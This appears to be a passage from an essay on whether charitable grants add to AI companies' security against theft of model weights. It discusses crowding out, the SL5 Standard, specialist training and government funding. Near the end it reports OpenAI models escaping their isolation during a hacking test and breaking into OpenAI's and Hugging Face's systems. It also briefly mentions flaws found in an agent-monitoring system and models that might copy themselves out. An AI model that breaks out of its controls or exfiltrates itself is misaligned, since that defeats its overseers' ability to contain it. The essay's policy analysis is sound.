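Mitch and colleagues grant that AI companies have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their property, plenty of money and strong technical staff. Their main reply to the objection is that companies in a race may treat security as a delay, especially if they think their competitors are cutting corners.

The historical cases probably make AI companies look worse than they should in one respect. RSA brought in only 4% of EMC's revenue, so EMC would have survived losing all of it. A company such as Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from its models, so its managers have strong reason to think about model theft. They can also learn from other companies' disasters, as Walker urged his audience to do. Google, Microsoft and RSA all made large changes after an attack, whereas Anthropic has delayed training to improve its security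 even though no theft of its weights is publicly known.

That advantage matters less when the victims are not the company's customers. Microsoft had to answer to the customers whose email the spies had read, and those customers could take their business elsewhere.

Security is also harder for AI companies than for many of the owners in these examples. A chemical plant's operator can notice a missing barrel by counting, but counting won't reveal that a file has been copied. The plant's layout also changes slowly, so a fence or a locked store stays useful for years. An AI company's systems keep growing, and Ladish points out that each new component gives attackers another place to start.

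There are so few leading AI companies that an inspector could know each of them well, which is impossible with a million health care organisations. Inspectors could also borrow more from the chemical industry when inspecting a data centre that only runs finished models than when inspecting a research office.

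## What outside money can add

According to the last step of the objection, any protection that companies don't buy is either worth little or something a charity couldn't buy either. But such protection can still be valuable, because theft also harms people outside the company. Whether a charity can buy it depends on how a company reacts when someone else offers to pay.

### When a grant replaces the company's own money

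The invented company from earlier makes the most profit by spending $90 million on security. If a funder gives it $30 million for the same measures, it will still want $90 million of security in total, because neither its losses from a theft nor the price of protection has changed. It will therefore spend $60 million of its own money and end up $30 million richer but no more secure.

The same holds for any gift f of up to $90 million:

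> company's own spending = $90 million − f

A larger gift raises the total only after the company has stopped paying altogether. To raise the total to $120 million, the funder would have to pay all of it, or four dollars for each extra dollar spent on security.

Economists developed the theory of crowding out for public goods, such as street lighting, which benefit everyone no matter who pays. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe a model in which two households give money to a public good and the government taxes them both to provide more of it. Each household cares only about the total amount of the good and what it has left for itself, so it cuts its gift by the amount of its tax, and the total stays the same. Subsidising the gifts has no effect either, because the households pay for the subsidy through their taxes. The government makes a difference only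 if it provides so much that the households stop giving.

A charity's gift differs from a tax-funded one because it makes the company richer. This wouldn't change security spending at a company that cares only about profit, but a public-spirited company might spend part of the gain on security. If it spent five cents of every extra dollar this way, the $30 million gift would add $1.5 million of protection.

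The lecture notes describe two cases in which crowding out is incomplete. People may enjoy the act of giving, or may benefit more from their own contribution than from someone else's. Either could apply to an AI company. It may want to keep telling customers how much it spends on security, and its own engineers may protect its systems better than outsiders could.

A matching grant would avoid some of the problem. Suppose the funder pays a quarter of every dollar spent on security. Each dollar of protection then costs the company 75 cents, so on the same curve total spending rises by $15 million, to about $105 million. The company pays $79 million and the funder pays $26 million. The chance of theft falls from 5% to about 4.3%. If a theft would cost everyone combined $200 billion, the expected loss falls by about $1.3 billion, which is about 50 times what the funder pays.

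This would be much harder with real companies. A funder couldn't tell what a company would have spent on security anyway, and the company would have a strong incentive to count ordinary office costs as security. Few donors would also want to give $26 million to a company that already has tens of billions.

### When a grant adds something

Outside money can't replace a company's own spending on something the company was never going to buy, such as the hypothetical $3 million test of a limit on outgoing data. Companies also underfund work that helps all of them. Suppose a design for safer hardware would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but no single company would spend $10 million to save $4 million, and each would prefer that the others paid. A funder who paid for the design would give the companies something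 they would not have developed themselves. But if one company stood to save $12 million, it would develop the design alone, and a funder who paid instead would only save that company $10 million. Shared research is therefore a good use of charitable money mainly when no single company would gain enough to pay for it alone.

Some work, such as inspection, loses its value when the company pays for it, because outsiders will wonder how hard the inspector looked. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) itself says that "self-assessment is not enough" and suggests that governments or a pooled fund could pay evaluators so that they don't depend on any one developer.

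When a grant only makes work happen sooner, its value depends on the kind of work. Getting a better login system two years earlier is worth little to outsiders, but for hardware that takes several years to develop, a two-year head start could determine whether the protection exists when companies need it.

### Who pays for which work

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of the grants it recommends. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is to pay most of them, and in 2026 many also came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Israel information security talent development* records a separate grant for training. The table gives examples from these records. Other donors may also have funded this work, so the sums are minimums.

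| Kind of work | Who mainly pays now | Charitable grants on record | What another grant would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine corporate security | AI companies | None in these records | Replace the company's money |
| Research towards SL5 | Charities, with staff time from AI companies | $439,000 for the organisation Security Level 5 (2026) | Mostly add |
| Shared standards | Companies for everyday practice, charities for defence against states | Part of the same $439,000 | Replace for everyday practice, add for defence against states |
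| Hardware protection | Chipmakers, investors and charities | $2.1 million for TamperSec, Trustless TEE and Ulyssean (2026) | Add to early research, replace once a product has buyers |
| Outside testing | AI companies, as the testers' clients | At least $775,000 for METR's general work (2026) | Add if the tester can publish without the company's approval |
| Specialists who understand catastrophic risks | AI companies, plus charities for some training | $139,228 for one pilot programme | Add if they do work no company would pay for |
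| Policy work | Charities, governments and the companies' own policy teams | About $1 million for RAND's technology and security policy centre (2025) | Mostly add |

The objection is right about routine security. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes a joint statement in which the two companies moved security upgrades to 2027 that they had planned for several years later. If a donor had offered to pay for those upgrades, the money would have replaced spending by two very rich companies.

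Companies also pay for some shared standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the founding members of an industry group for common security practices. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* presents the group as a collective investment. Everyday practices benefit every member immediately, so the group doesn't need charitable funding. Defence against a top-priority state operation would cost each member much more, for much less benefit.

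Hardware is a more mixed case. A chipmaker will develop a safer chip if enough customers ask for one, but they may not ask until they need it. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $4.1 million for work on "FlexHEGs", devices attached to AI chips that could enforce rules on how people use them. One recipient was TamperSec, whose 2026 grant is for both protecting model weights and checking how companies use their chips. These purposes overlap because a device must resist attackers with physical access to it, whether it enforces rules or protects secrets.

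For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which work deserves priority. The group ranked a public collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective project, followed by specifications for top-tier red-teaming. Both are cheap, and any company could use them whether or not it had paid for them. The project ranked most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, which only a government can carry out. Protecting weights during computation came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing them came eighth.

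The paper's lead author and two co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security reviews to AI companies and governments. They disclose that Irregular could profit if people follow the recommendations, and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias, but the high rank for testing specifications still deserves more caution than the rank for a free collection of tools.

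Irregular's business also shows that companies do buy outside tests. A company wants to know about holes that criminals could use, so a grant for an ordinary test would mostly replace money the company would have spent anyway. But a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to keep embarrassing results quiet. A charity can pay for an independent tester and a published result. For example, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit with charitable support, found holes in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents.

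### What donors got with the SL5 Standard

The most ambitious project on the list is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for stopping attacks by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, which wrote it, started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. In a talk that May, *Security* (2025), its co-leader Lisa Thiergart said the group had about 40 people and was working quietly. By March 2026 its technical side alone had 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

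The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records show a $400,000 grant from Tallinn to the Institute for Security and Technology in 2024. The grant was for general support and came before the task force existed, so the amount that went towards the standard is unknown. The task force has since become a separate organisation, Security Level 5. The fund recommended $34,000 from Tallinn and $405,000 from Moskovitz for it in 2026.

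AI companies contributed staff time. If 100 specialists each gave 20 hours of work worth $200 an hour, their time was worth $400,000, nearly as much as the 2026 grants. The draft's acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief information security officer by name, with a note that being listed doesn't mean endorsing everything in it.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to let a company switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It is written as additions to a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, so their engineers can see what is new.

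A company that followed the draft would develop and train its models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, every machine with direct access to the weights would sit in a "Weight Enclave" in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run there, and researchers couldn't write and try out programs on the spot. A physical limit would keep data from leaving quickly even if every other defence failed. Staff who needed to move more than the limit allowed would have to carry it out on encrypted drives.

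The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have shielded walls, no wireless devices, and double doors that let in one person at a time. Nobody could be alone in the most sensitive areas. Staff would have one of five levels of trust, with closer vetting and monitoring at each higher level, and some would face restrictions after leaving the company.

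Parts of this may not be possible yet. Existing chips don't meet all the requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely partly on the computer's main processor to protect them, and commercial designs generally don't assume that an attacker can reach the hardware. Screening training data for hidden attacks is an unsolved research problem. Limits on moving data between buildings may rule out training a model across several data centres. The task force doesn't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. The draft discusses AI models that might try to copy themselves out of a company, but it has no measures designed specifically for them.

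No company appears to have publicly adopted the standard. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for the MATS research training programme, says the task force will build a prototype data centre with leading AI companies this year. The task force also plans to work on voluntary standards with NIST, the US standards agency, and to measure how an isolated network affects researchers' productivity. If it publishes that measurement, companies and legislators will have a much better idea of how much productivity is lost to strict security.

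The draft probably would not have appeared this soon without charitable money. RAND defined SL5 in 2024, and no AI company had published detailed requirements for it since. A company that paid to develop and publish them would have given its competitors the same plan for free. The companies lent staff to the work, which suggests they saw some value in it, though not necessarily enough to organise it themselves.

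Supporters of the objection can reasonably reply that a company might eventually pay for SL5 itself. The draft's expected main user is a company that has almost automated AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would have a stronger commercial reason to protect the model. But chip designers need years to add security features, and a customer has to request them while the design is still open. A company that waits until SL5 is profitable may be unable to buy it. In this case, the grants mainly helped the work start earlier.

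So far, though, the standard hasn't protected any weights. The donors' spending on it will improve security only if the companies build something that follows it.

### Whether specialists are still scarce

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that work on global catastrophic risks could use about 3 to 15 security experts, mostly for AI. They thought the number would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years and could plausibly exceed 75. In 2022 people in the same circles were still urging others to take up security work. Chaver's later estimate already exceeds 25, although she counted contributors to certain problems rather than people in particular jobs.

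These appeals date from when AI companies were much smaller and poorer, so they are weak evidence about today's job market. The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era* (2026) reports that hiring of security experts has picked up, with cybersecurity postings on the job site Glassdoor up 11% in the first quarter from a year earlier. Employers need people to deal with bugs in AI-written code and with models that can find software flaws. But DigiconAsia reports that a 2025 survey of more than 16,000 professionals by ISC2, an association for security workers, found that tight budgets now cause more of the staff shortfall than a lack of talent does.

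Companies that offer $500,000 salaries don't have the tight budgets that hospitals and small businesses do. The leading AI companies are competing for a small group of people who have defended systems against a state. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* looked at three years of advertisements on 80,000 Hours' job board and found that information security was a very important skill in AI labs. So there may be too few people who can defend an AI lab against a state, even if plenty can secure an ordinary business.

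Training can increase the supply of security specialists, whereas a charity that funded higher salaries would mostly move them between employers. If the $139,228 pilot programme produced even one capable specialist who would otherwise have worked on something else, it did so for less than a typical year's salary in counterintelligence at an AI company. But the gain would be much smaller if that specialist took a job the company would have filled anyway.

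The gain is larger when the specialist does work that no company would have paid for. Chaver writes that organisations outside the labs need people with strong technical security skills who also understand catastrophic risks and policy. She considers work at the labs more urgent and more direct, but thinks outsiders can test solutions that the labs will need later. The SL5 group's training programme is also for such people. The group asks applicants for at least three years of engineering experience and evidence that they have led a project, so it is trying to turn capable engineers into leaders.

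### Whether governments and start-ups will pay instead

Governments bear much of the harm when a rival state steals from an AI lab, so they have a better reason than a company does to pay for preventing it. Some already fund research; Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, supports outside work on AI security and safety through its *Grants* programmes.

Nevo's essay for IFP, an American think tank, proposes a far larger effort. The US defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite vulnerable software, and would work with the National Science Foundation on safer AI hardware. The defence or energy department would first build small, secure data centres to run finished models, then full-scale ones at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using stolen logins, unknown software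 flaws and physical break-ins.

A charity couldn't do most of this, because it can't spend tens of billions on a data centre or lawfully hire the CIA. But it can pay engineers to work out designs that a government might later build, as Security Level 5 is doing. If the government then pays for construction, the grants will have made its programme faster and perhaps better. Otherwise, the designs may go unused.

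AI companies have asked governments to impose security duties on them. In its June framework, Anthropic proposes that large developers maintain strong security against both outsiders and insiders, and make it stricter as the consequences of a theft worsen. Developers would regularly test their defences and tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

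The reporting duty could change a company's incentives even if the agency did nothing else. The company in the earlier example would lose $8 billion if a theft became public and nothing if it stayed secret. If the duty raised the chance of exposure from one in four to one in two, the company's expected loss from a theft would double to $4 billion, and it would want to spend more on protection. The duty might also give it another reason not to investigate, though independent tests could help offset that.

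During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After this accident, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity and to require developers to secure their systems. Aalok Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, finds deep flaws in both the security of leading AI companies and the rules that govern them.

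Such proposals support the objection in one respect, because companies that want security laws may not need a charity to campaign for them. But the effect of a law depends on its details. Anthropic's framework doesn't name a security level, and "scaled to the consequences" could mean SL3 or SL5. The companies will have their own people ready to advise on what it should mean, and a charity can pay for experts who don't work for the companies.

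Members of the US Congress were discussing several bills on frontier AI in December 2026, but none had become law. A funder who expects a strong law soon should put less value on work that the law would make companies pay for, and more on work that helps legislators write the law or inspectors enforce it.

Start-ups may fill some of the gap. Irregular already earns money by testing AI systems, and Watertight AI, co-founded by another *AI Security Priorities* co-author, is developing tools to monitor AI agents. Thousands of businesses may want to monitor their agents, so ordinary investors can expect a return. A device that stops a state from opening up an AI server has far fewer likely buyers, and they may not want it for years.

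This is probably why hardware start-ups such as TamperSec appear on a list of charitable grants. A grant can keep such a company going until an AI company or a government becomes its customer. But if investors would have put up the money anyway, the grant mostly makes the start-up's owners richer, so a donor should check this first.

Some of the money could also come from people who became rich through AI. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, suggests that AI companies, their staff and the OpenAI Foundation should pay for research on stronger security and share the results. The foundation has promised an initial $25 billion to charitable causes, and its stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. In October 2025, about 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares.

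Donors with this much money could pay for projects that the Survival and Flourishing Fund can't afford. But their money could crowd out a lab's own spending, just as any other donor's could. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for OpenAI's routine security, OpenAI could spend less of its own money, which would benefit its shareholders, including the foundation.

### Whether the sums are too small to matter

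The $439,000 for Security Level 5 is about what Anthropic earned every five minutes in the first nine months of 2026. If AI companies aren't planning for attacks by states because strict security would cost billions and slow their research, a few hundred thousand dollars seems unlikely to change their minds. Larger charitable budgets would not help much if they paid for things companies already buy.

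This is a good argument against paying for protection itself, but a small sum can still affect how other people spend much larger ones. RAND's 2024 study is the best example. Although it did not secure any lab itself, two years later reviewers used its security levels to rate OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic used them to describe the security it recommends for its whole industry. A government that wants to require strict security can now refer to a level that companies and their critics both recognise.

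In the example with the $90 million budget, raising the company's spending to the level that is best for everyone would produce a net benefit of $8.1 billion. A $1 million grant would therefore be worth making if it had more than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing that increase.

That calculation sets too low a bar. With billions of dollars at stake, a project needs only one chance in 8,000 of working, and its supporters can claim that for almost any project, including one with no chance at all. Some projects may even do harm. A poor standard, for example, could lead companies to spend money on the wrong defences, or let them claim to be secure because they had completed a checklist.

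Donors therefore need evidence that larger spenders are responding. For the SL5 Standard, this evidence could appear well before any company reaches SL5. An AI company might ask a chipmaker for one of the missing security features, reserve a building that meets the requirements, or let the task force publish how the prototype affected the productivity of the company's researchers. If none of this happens within a year or two, the standard probably isn't changing what companies buy, and donors would do better to pay for independent testing or help writing the law.
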